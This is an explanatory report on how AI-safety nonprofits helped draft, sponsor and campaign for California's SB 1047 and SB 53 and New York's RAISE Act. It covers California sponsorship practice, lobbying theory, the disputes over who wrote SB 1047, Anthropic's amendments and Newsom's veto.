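# AI-safety advocacy groups as drafters and sponsors of frontier AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

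## The three bills, the groups behind them and what a sponsor does

Between 2023 and 2026, legislators in California and New York considered the first US state bills on the most powerful AI models. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law at the end of 2025, and the legislature then amended it. A few small nonprofits concerned with catastrophic AI risk helped write these bills, sponsored them or campaigned for them.

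Opponents, most of them in the technology industry, argued that the nonprofits had written the bills and that the legislators had mainly lent their names. They thought this mattered because some of the nonprofits had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using reasoning and evidence, and part of which prioritizes catastrophic risks, including those from AI. They argued that people with a fringe belief in near-term catastrophe had found a way to put that belief into state law. This argument holds only if the groups wrote the bills, their view is fringe, and the bills contain that view.

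### The bills

All three bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the drafters relied mainly on the computing power a developer uses in training. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the spring 2024 version of that bill covered a model if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks. The RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate requires both more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. An early version of SB 53 used only a dollar threshold. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it applied only to developers who had trained a model with at least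 $100 million worth of computing power, an amount few companies in the world spend on training a single model.

The bills differed a good deal in what they required of those companies, and SB 1047 required the most. According to the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the means to shut the model down completely before training began. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass-casualty or very costly harms. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the state's Attorney General could have sued. SB 53, as it stood in April 2025, was far narrower. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The RAISE Act, like SB 1047, began by requiring developers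 to have safety protocols and follow them.

The vote counts below come from legislative records because press accounts of the same votes disagree. The records also differ on the Senate's last vote on SB 1047, which is 29–9 in the bill history in LegiScan's *Comments* (2024) but 30–9 on the vote page for the same roll call. The Senate's first vote on that bill comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the SB 53 votes come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The New York dates come from Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) and LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* (2025).

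| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Sen. Scott Wiener | Sen. Scott Wiener | Assemblymember Alex Bores; Sen. Andrew Gounardes |
| Formal outside sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security California Action; Encode Justice | Encode; Economic Security California Action; Secure AI Project | None (New York has no such designation) |
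| Floor votes | Senate 32–1 (May 2024); Assembly 48–16 (28 August 2024); Senate, on the amended text, 29–9 (29 August 2024) | Senate 37–0 (28 May 2025); Assembly 59–7 (12 September 2025); Senate, on the amended text, 29–8 (13 September 2025) | Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025 |
| Outcome | Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; the legislature amended it in 2026 |

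The Senate's second vote on each California bill was more divided than its first. The text had changed between the two votes, which is one reason it is hard to say who wrote each bill.

### What a sponsor does in California

In most American legislatures, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. California calls that member the author and uses "sponsor" for whoever brought the author the idea or the language, usually an outside organization. Some official analyses list the sponsor under the heading "source". California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* quotes the state's Office of Legislative Counsel, which defines a sponsor as the legislator, person or group who "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage".

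People who work in the state capitol use the word more loosely than that. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, a 2015 investigation by the San Francisco public broadcaster, collected their definitions. A former lobbyist included drafting the bill and its talking points and lobbying for it. A union official spoke of working closely with the author and running a public campaign. The legislative director of a taxpayers' association said that sponsorship "means we take ownership". Senator Jerry Hill gave the narrowest definition, counting a bill as sponsored only if an outside group controls it throughout, including which amendments to accept.

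A sponsored bill usually starts with a group that has an idea or a finished text and looks for a legislator to carry it, since only legislators can introduce bills. Sometimes legislators ask groups for ideas instead, and some run "there ought to be a law" contests for the public. The choice of legislator matters a lot, and a lobbyist will want someone who cares about the subject and has the standing to get a bill through committee.

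The group's own lawyers or technical staff often write the draft. KQED's main example was a 2015 bill to loosen a rule in California's carbon market. Its sponsor, a manufacturers' association, had asked "technical and legal experts" to draft the language, and the bill's author, Assemblymember Ken Cooley, said he was not an energy expert. The legislator then sends the draft to the Legislative Counsel's office, whose nonpartisan lawyers put it into statutory form, fit it into the existing codes and write the digest at the top. They work for the legislature and leave policy decisions to the legislator. A legislator without finished text can introduce an intent bill, which only states what the legislator means to do, and add the operative language later.

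The bill then goes to committee, where sponsors often write the talking points and lead the testimony for it. The committee staff's analysis of the bill is the only official notice to the public that a sponsor exists. Staff take the sponsor's name from a background form that the author's office fills in, and KQED found no rule in either house requiring legislators to disclose a sponsor or describe its work. Lobbying reports list the bills a group worked on but not what it did on them.

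Legislators then amend the bill, often many times. Committee chairs, state agencies, affected companies and the governor's staff all ask for changes, and the sponsor usually joins the talks alongside the author's office. But a sponsor cannot amend the bill itself. The author has to accept a change, or a committee or the full house has to adopt it. The bill history on LegiScan shows that legislators amended SB 53 seven times between its introduction in January 2025 and its passage that September, before the governor signed it.

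After the final vote, the sponsor writes to the governor to ask for a signature, and opponents write to ask for a veto. SB 53 reached Newsom on 23 September 2025, and he signed it six days later. A California governor cannot change a bill's wording at this stage, so any bargaining over the wording has to happen while the bill is still before the legislature.

New York differs on both points. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Bores as the RAISE Act's "sponsor" and seventeen other Assembly members as co-sponsors. The Senate's version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), carries the names of Gounardes and twelve other senators. Neither lists an outside organization, because in New York only legislators can be sponsors. An advocacy group there can do everything a California sponsor does without any official document recording it in that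 role. New York's governor also has more room to bargain late, because the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, to change it.

### How common sponsored bills are

Outside drafting is an old and common practice in California, where the term "sponsor" goes back at least to the 1920s. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022), the fullest academic count, uses official bill analyses from 1993 to 2014. It found that 40% of the bills introduced in that period had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of the bills that became law.

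Journalists have reported much lower figures for recent sessions. The San Jose Mercury News found sponsors on 39% of bills in 2007–08. KQED found them on about 15% in 2013–14 (716 of 4,800) and about 5% by mid-April 2015 (49 of the 908 bills with published analyses). It seems unlikely that outside groups lost interest so quickly. Staff and lobbyists told KQED that legislators had become reluctant to name sponsors after the Mercury News ran a critical series in 2010. Some of the gap may also come from KQED's method, which was to search the analyses for variations of "sponsored by". That would miss a group listed only under "source". Even unpopular sponsors are sometimes named, as the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds was on a bill from 2001–02.

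In the 2013–14 session, 67% of bills with a listed sponsor became law, compared with 43% of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. Legislators defeated 28% of the sponsored bills and 50% of all bills, and the rest stalled. Of the 120 legislators, 116 carried at least one sponsored bill that session, and 20 carried ten or more.

Those figures don't isolate the effect of sponsorship, because competent lobbyists pick promising bills and capable authors, and some of these bills would have passed anyway. Kroeger compared sponsored bills with unsponsored ones that were similar on a number of measured traits, and sponsorship was still linked with passage. This comparison cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how ripe an issue was for legislation. Kroeger also found that legislators rely less on group bills as they gain experience.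 Wiener was already an experienced legislator when he introduced SB 1047, having sat in the Senate since 2016.

Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* reports that labor unions and liberal public interest groups are the most frequent sponsors of California bills, and that local governments, state agencies and trade associations are also common sponsors. Having an outside sponsor therefore did not distinguish SB 1047 or SB 53 from hundreds of other California bills. Anything unusual about the two bills must come from who their sponsors were or what those sponsors put into the text.

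A more general complaint about sponsored bills is that legislators do not understand the bills they carry and let the sponsor make the decisions. California Globe rejects this as a misunderstanding of the process, saying that members and their staff know what is in their bills and do not hand over the decisions. Former state senator Joe Simitian said legislators are responsible for asking whether a proposal helps a narrow interest or the public. Both are claims about how legislators should behave or generally do, so they cannot show how a particular legislator handled a particular bill.

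### Lobbying as a subsidy

Political scientists had two standard explanations for why a legislator would accept text and labor from an outside group and what the group gets in return. Neither fits a small nonprofit very well. One treats lobbying as an exchange, typically of campaign money for votes. The other treats it as persuasion, in which lobbyists use information to change legislators' minds.

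Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, began from three facts that neither answer explains well. Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to win over the undecided. Campaign contributions are also strangely small. In one careful study they discuss, farm groups added an estimated $180 to their usual contributions during debate on the 1985 farm bill. And public interest groups with no campaign money or mass membership get plenty of access, and legislators' offices regularly call them to testify.

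Their alternative starts from the fact that a legislator's office has limited hours, staff and knowledge, while the member cares about several issues, some more than others. A lobbyist is a specialist with time to spend on one of them. Hall and Deardorff model the legislator as dividing a fixed stock of effort between progress on one issue, A, and progress on everything else. This trade-off is the legislator's budget line. In their account, lobbying differs from persuasion because it moves this line, letting the legislator achieve more, without changing what the legislator wants.

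The line can move in two ways. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the legislator had already decided to give, the help is a simple grant. It saves the office some hours, and the legislator may well spend most of them on other issues. But much of what a lobbyist offers is useful only if the office also does some work. Staff have to review the draft amendment, adapt it and find votes for it. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. For example, if a group adds one hour of work for every hour the office spends on issue A, each office hour produces two hours' worth of progress. In general, with *m* hours of help per office hour, the same progress on A takes 1/(1+*m*) of the office time it took before. This gives the legislator a reason to move effort toward A. Under the model's assumptions, progress on A rises by more than with a simple grant, while progress on the other issues may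 rise or fall.

This account predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, leave opponents alone and seldom help uncommitted legislators, who might waste the help. Among equally committed allies, they will favor the most effective, such as committee leaders. Legislators will also give access to like-minded groups that can't help them at election time, because those groups can still supply research, drafting and political intelligence.

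This account describes the AI bills' sponsors rather well, and it somewhat weakens the charge that they wrote the bills. A group can draft every word of a bill while the legislator pursues a goal they already had. Hall and Deardorff observe that allied legislators then seem to be working for the group when they are really working for themselves, so outsiders can't tell the two cases apart.

The theory does not imply that sponsors are harmless. Hall and Deardorff argue that interest groups gain influence through the subsidy, because they decide which legislators get extra capacity and for what. They built the model with Congress in mind and offer it as a complement to older theories. For AI bills, the theory's weak point is probably its assumption that legislators can tell what a group wants. Hall and Deardorff defend the assumption by arguing that groups state their positions in public and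 that being caught lying ends a lobbyist's career. That defense is reasonable, but a legislator may know exactly what a group wants and still be unable to judge what a technical definition in its draft will do. A senator who shares the goal of preventing disasters could adopt a threshold or a standard of care without seeing how much it covers. The opponents' charge is strongest in that situation, and only the history of each bill can show whether it arose.

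### The four groups

The **Center for AI Safety** is a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Its director, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. Its stated aim is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI. It became widely known in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed its one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, formally co-sponsored SB 1047.

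Tax law explains why there are two organizations. The parent is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but the law restricts its lobbying. A charity may either keep lobbying to an "insubstantial" part of its work, a limit that Congress never defined, or choose a fixed scale. Under that scale, its lobbying budget can be 20% of its first $500,000 of annual charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $5 million could spend $400,000 on lobbying. An organization under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without these limits, but its donors get no deduction. Many charities that want to campaign for bills therefore set up a sister 501(c)(4) with its own accounts, as environmental and civil liberties groups have done for decades.

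**Encode** was called Encode Justice until after the fight over SB 1047. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at 15, to campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. It grew into a network of student volunteers whose agenda included facial recognition, bias and deepfakes as well as catastrophic risk. In the autumn of 2025 it still had only three full-time employees, including its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

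**Economic Security California Action** fits the opponents' description least. It is the California advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, which Natalie Foster, Dorian Warren and the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes started in 2016 to promote a guaranteed income. Teri Olle led the California group during both campaigns. Its main concerns are household incomes and the concentration of corporate power. Much of its interest in the AI bills was in CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Both California bills contained a version of it, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the SB 1047 version as a way to let more people take part in developing AI.

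**Secure AI Project**, the newest of the four, is a small policy organization that works on legislation to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It first appears on the SB 53 list. Its co-founders include Nick Beckstead, a philosopher by training who had worked in effective altruist grantmaking, and Thomas Woodside, who previously worked at the Center for AI Safety.

The list of sponsors changed between the two California bills. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored only SB 1047 and Secure AI Project only SB 53, although some of the same people were involved throughout. The public argument also changed. In their joint letter for SB 53, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, the three sponsors argued that a company's own researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know of a serious danger,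 and that their contracts might stop them from reporting it. That argument doesn't depend on any particular view of when AI might cause a catastrophe.

### What it means to have written a bill

Saying that someone "wrote" a bill can mean several things, and arguments about these bills often shift between these meanings. The simplest is that they supplied the text, which depends on whose document the legislator's office started from and how much of it survived. The best evidence for this is the drafts and the recollections of the people who exchanged them. An official list of sponsors is weaker evidence, because it can omit a group that supplied text. In a case KQED reported, airlines drafted language for a tax bill that Hill then carried, but Hill did not consider the bill sponsored, so no analysis described it that way.

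Hill's reason was that a bill's author decides what goes into it, whoever wrote the first draft. Another test is therefore who had the final say. A legislator who rejected a sponsor's wording, or accepted a change the sponsor disliked, was clearly in charge. If the two never disagreed, it is harder to tell, because a legislator who shared the sponsor's views and one who deferred to the sponsor would both have accepted the wording.

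Another test of who shaped a law is who negotiated the changes to it. After seven sets of amendments, much of the wording may come from people who opposed the original bill. A company that gets a duty removed from a bill has shaped it as surely as the group that put the duty in. This test matters most in New York, where a governor can reopen the text after both houses have passed it.

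## Who wrote SB 1047

### From conversations to an intent bill

Scott Wiener represents San Francisco in the state Senate, and many of the people who build advanced AI, or worry about it, live in his district. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told 80,000 Hours, a podcast close to effective altruism, that talking to such people got Wiener interested. The New York Times reported that in 2023 Wiener attended a series of "A.I. salons" in the city, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, quoted that report and added that someone had asked the author's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She met him at his office and heard a few months later that he had taken her pitch to heart. That meeting sounds like informal lobbying, and it suggests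 that people worried about AI had reached Wiener before any group sponsored a bill.

In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener published an intent bill, SB 294. His office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that such a bill could not move through the legislature so late in the year, and that he wanted reactions before writing the full text. The outline would have required companies training models above some level of computing power to tell the state which dangers they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. A reviewing body would have checked these plans and carried out audits. The outline also included liability for companies that failed to take precautions, identity checks on the largest customers of cloud computing companies, and a public computing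 cluster called CalCompute. It left the technical details open, and the law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that Wiener had not proposed a definition of a frontier model.

Most of SB 1047's main parts were therefore public five months before Wiener introduced it, but AI-safety researchers had already influenced them. Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and its founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed SB 294 in the press release. Christiano argued that AI companies need clear policies for spotting early signs of dangerous capabilities and reacting to them, which is roughly what SB 294 proposed. The office said it had also consulted experts in industry and academia but didn't name them.

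### Who supplied the text

According to Calvin, Wiener then looked for organizations to help turn the outline into a full bill, and contacted the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Calvin described their work as "putting additional technical meat on the bones".

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Calvin said that the Center for AI Safety had created the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries, and the center wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work than a charity can. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of the bill, quoted the interview in July 2024 and later corrected its timeline after hearing from Calvin. In the corrected version, Wiener contacted the center, the center set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill. But Pirate Wires also reported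 Calvin as saying that the fund came into being after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor", which would put the request before the fund's creation. In both versions, Wiener approached the center about legislation, whereas more usually a group with a finished draft looks for a legislator to carry it.

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, each sponsor praised something different. Calvin stressed precautions against severe risks, along with access to AI for academics and startups. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice was pleased to see "youth input embedded in this landmark bill", though she didn't say which parts had come from it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California talked mainly about CalCompute and the handful of companies that dominate the AI market.

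Economic Security California Action generally gets the credit for CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, wrote that the group had come up with the idea and that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wishes with those of the safety groups. The dates don't quite fit that account. Calvin said the sponsors joined only after SB 294, but SB 294 already contained CalCompute, and Wiener's office said at the time that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. If Calvin is right, Economic Security either adopted an idea that Wiener already had or had been talking to him earlier. None of the safety provisions depended on CalCompute.

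Some of the rest came from the federal government. Calvin said that the bill took its categories of danger from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Wiener also said he drew heavily on the order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. Calvin said the bill's duties turned into law voluntary promises that AI companies had already made, such as those to the White House. The policy writer Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the executive order's computing thresholds reflected the influence of the same AI-safety groups, because in 2023 they were almost the only ones advising legislators on the subject.

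Pirate Wires made the boldest claim about authorship, in an article mainly about Dan Hendrycks's business interests. It said the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name", citing the May interview, in which Calvin said Wiener had approached the sponsors for help "fleshing that out", meaning SB 294. When the host asked in the same interview who the bill's "author" was, Calvin answered that the sponsors had "provided technical advising" and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. Pirate Wires printed this answer too, and asked whether the difference was only semantic.

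Ball repeated the "in all but name" charge later that summer, referring readers to Pirate Wires for the details, and called Hendrycks the bill's "intellectual driving force". Twelve days after the Pirate Wires article, Ars Technica went further. Its article, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *From sci-fi to state law* (2024), called Hendrycks the "original drafter" but gave no source. The closest support in the article is a quotation from Daniel Jeffries, a critic of the bill, who said that nonprofits like Hendrycks's center had originally drafted it. In June, Quach (2024) had interviewed Hendrycks for the news site Semafor and, in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, called him only "one of the chief backers". None of these writers reported seeing a draft by Hendrycks or speaking to anyone who had. The only first-hand evidence any of them offered about the drafting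 was Calvin's interview, in which he made a weaker claim.

"Technical advising" probably understates the sponsors' part. Turning an outline that didn't define its main term into a working statute takes a lot of drafting, and Calvin's later remark about "meat on the bones" suggests that the sponsors did a good share of it. In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill. Nobody seems to have published the drafts exchanged, so it's impossible to say who wrote particular clauses. Most likely, the sponsors and Wiener's staff wrote the February text together from an outline that Wiener had already published, and the Action Fund supplied much of the technical language.

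### What the bill required

The February version of the bill exempted developers from most of its other duties if they could make a "positive safety determination" about a model. In *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the law firm Foley described this as a reasonable belief that the model had no hazardous capability and didn't come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed what remained of this exemption, so the duties applied to every covered model.

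Under the committee's text, before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and have a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, and describe when the developer would shut the model down. Senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, add safeguards, and make sure as far as reasonably possible that others could trace the model's actions back to it.

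The developer then had to certify its compliance each year to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The bill also protected employees who reported violations. Cloud companies had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and had to publish uniform prices.

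The committee's staff also found a technical weakness in the draft. Companies often fine-tune existing models, or train them further on new data, and the bill had to settle when responsibility passes from the original developer to whoever did the fine-tuning. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), responsibility never passed under the 16 May version, so a second company could alter a model indefinitely without taking on liability. Under the version that reached the committee, responsibility passed once the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the bill's threshold for training a new model.

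Staff doubted that this would work either. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI said that fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, starts to change a model's behavior. That is about 65 million times less text. So somebody else could have changed a model thoroughly while its original developer was still responsible for it. The committee let the Frontier Model Division adjust the computing thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million cost condition.

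Wiener had apparently accepted a technical definition without realizing how broad it was, but the legislature had some ability to catch such mistakes itself. The same committee's amendments added mandatory outside audits, initially set to begin in 2028. Pirate Wires had presented such audits as something that might benefit Hendrycks.

### Who had the final say

Opposition grew in the spring, and on 20 May 2024 Wiener published *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), which defended the bill as "light touch" and invited suggestions. He wrote that he had "personally rejected" three stronger ideas: automatic liability for any damage a model caused, a state license for releasing a model, and a right for any member of the public to sue. He attributed these ideas to "major voices in the AI space" and never said that a sponsor had proposed them, so the letter doesn't prove that he overruled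 his sponsors. Calvin later told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI-safety community wanted stronger measures of this sort and that the bill had none of them.

Calvin said that some legislators defer heavily to the people helping them, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to make sure he agreed with the approach. Both men had reasons to say such things, since neither a legislator nor a sponsor benefits if the legislator looks like a front. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) reported a more telling account from someone working on the bill, who said that Wiener had lost political partners over it and kept going because he thought the risks were real. Ball attributed Wiener's persistence to his long association with effective altruists through housing campaigns. Both explanations are consistent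 with Wiener agreeing with his sponsors, but Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying predicts that outsiders will struggle to tell agreement from deference.

The sponsors' public campaign was close to Wiener's own. Hendrycks posted a detailed defense of the bill soon after its introduction and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged readers to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for the bill before the Assembly's judiciary committee. None of this is unusual for a California sponsor. The sponsors' campaign site also carried Wiener's open letter and, in August, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin's list of Wiener's latest amendments. The list credited the changes to Wiener, but Calvin described them in detail before the legislature had updated the bill's public text, so Wiener's office must have kept the Action Fund well informed.

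### False claims about the bill

Much of the argument over the summer concerned things that were not in the bill. The most dramatic claim was probably the one about perjury. Developers had to make their certifications under penalty of perjury, and the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In California, perjury requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false, and Wiener pointed out that courts do not convict people of it for honest mistakes. The critics' stronger argument was that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the charge. Brookings acknowledged this concern but noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases, because intent is hard to prove.

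The shutdown duty worried people who publish open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers, and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that this "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. Wiener had written in May that the duty covered only models still in the developer's possession. Brookings agreed that the early versions were clear about this, but found that the amendment of 20 June had made it unclear. One clause limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer", while another applied it to "a covered model" with no limit. Li was wrong about what the bill was meant to do, but the text could be read her way until the final amendments added the missing limit.

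This correction did not address open-source developers' deeper worry that a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless in itself, because its safeguards were so easy to remove. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip them from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Ball thought this liability would gradually end open frontier models. The law in this area was unsettled, and Brookings answered that ordinary negligence law might already lead to the same result, in which case the bill changed little.

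Opponents also said that the bill would crush startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that it would hinder innovation and investment. In its reply to Wiener, the firm also claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of what the original training had cost, but Brookings attributed this claim to a misreading of the word "developer". By August the bill applied only to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The complaint about startups had been more reasonable in the spring, when the bill had a fixed threshold of computing operations and no cost condition. Computing gets cheaper every year, so small companies could eventually have afforded to train models above that threshold. Wiener conceded in May that the wording might burden small developers and academics, and the cost condition was in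 the text by June.

### The amendments of 15 August

Anthropic, which develops frontier models and would have had to comply with the bill, made the most detailed requests for changes. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature adopted all of the company's proposed amendments. Calvin later stressed that this meant the company was neutral, and that people had mistaken the letter for opposition.

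Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which under the bill meant that the state could fine a company for an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol looked like. Its own leaders had spent months writing one, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. Anthropic proposed that companies should have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but could decide what went into it. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had materially contributed to it.

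Under this approach, companies could learn as they went, and the state would not write bad practices into law. The drawback is that the main penalty would come only after many people had died or the damage had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Wiener told Lovely that his team was positive about the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals but that he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

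He gave up most of it on 15 August, when the bill passed out of the Appropriations Committee with a long list of amendments. The table compares the earlier text and Anthropic's requests with the changes that Calvin listed. Where Calvin's list doesn't cover a point, the last column relies on Anthropic's second letter, of 21 August.

| Provision | Earlier text | Anthropic's request | After 15 August |
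|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it and let the existing Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold | Division abolished; the agency updates the threshold, issues guidance and writes binding rules for auditors |
| Fines before any harm | Allowed | Only for failing to write, publish or follow a protocol, for false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Only for violations that create an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
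| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as a factor |
| False certification | Perjury | Remove the criminal penalty | Removed; existing law on false documents applies |
| Safety tests | Specified before training | Less precise requirements | Recorded before release |
| Fine-tuning that transfers responsibility | 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million |
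| Uniform public prices | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The change to "reasonable care" replaced an unfamiliar standard, "reasonable assurance", with one that courts have applied for centuries. A developer meets the new standard by taking the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Researchers at Caltech had objected that it was virtually impossible to guarantee a model's safety, although the old text stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings thought that this misunderstanding had probably contributed to the phrase's removal, and that the new standard would likely be less rigorous on safety but provide more legal certainty.

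Brookings called the change to enforcement the most significant amendment, attributed it to Anthropic's request, and judged that it greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. It also wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. That slightly overstates the change because, as Anthropic (2024) noted in its letter of 21 August, the Attorney General could still seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury.

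Anthropic was not behind every change. Calvin said that the limit on fine-tuning was meant to protect open-source developers, and that both startups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rules. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had raised some fair points about whether California could staff a new regulator, but that the state also had a very large budget deficit and the Appropriations Committee wanted savings. Wiener similarly said that he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

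In its second letter, to Newsom, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but said it wasn't certain. It still worried about the state's power over auditors, the injunctions, and the cloud and reporting rules that Wiener had kept. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who in its view had taken too long to care about unnecessary burdens. Anthropic was harsher when it endorsed SB 53 the following year, saying that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort.

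If authorship belongs to whoever negotiated the changes, a company that the bill would have regulated had as good a claim to the August text as anyone outside the legislature. The amendments are also the best evidence that the sponsors did not control the bill. Wiener weakened its enforcement despite his earlier reluctance, and the sponsors went along without objecting in public. Calvin's list presents the new limits as clarifications, so it is hard to know whether Wiener overruled the sponsors or they all agreed that the changes were needed to win votes.

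The concessions won over few opponents. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed the bill. They wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development, and OpenAI added that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked. Calvin argued that many opponents cared less about this bill than about stopping other states from copying it.

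### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, one day before his deadline. In his veto message, which Astral Codex Ten quoted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. He also thought it was a mistake to regulate models by size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He accepted that AI needed safety rules and appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise on them.

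Wiener replied that the governor had contradicted himself in the message by faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that the governor's office had not raised these points in time to amend the text. In the same press release from Wiener's office, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Olle blamed the influence of a wealthy industry that wanted to stay unregulated. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said that young people would have to live with the damage if AI companies went unchecked.

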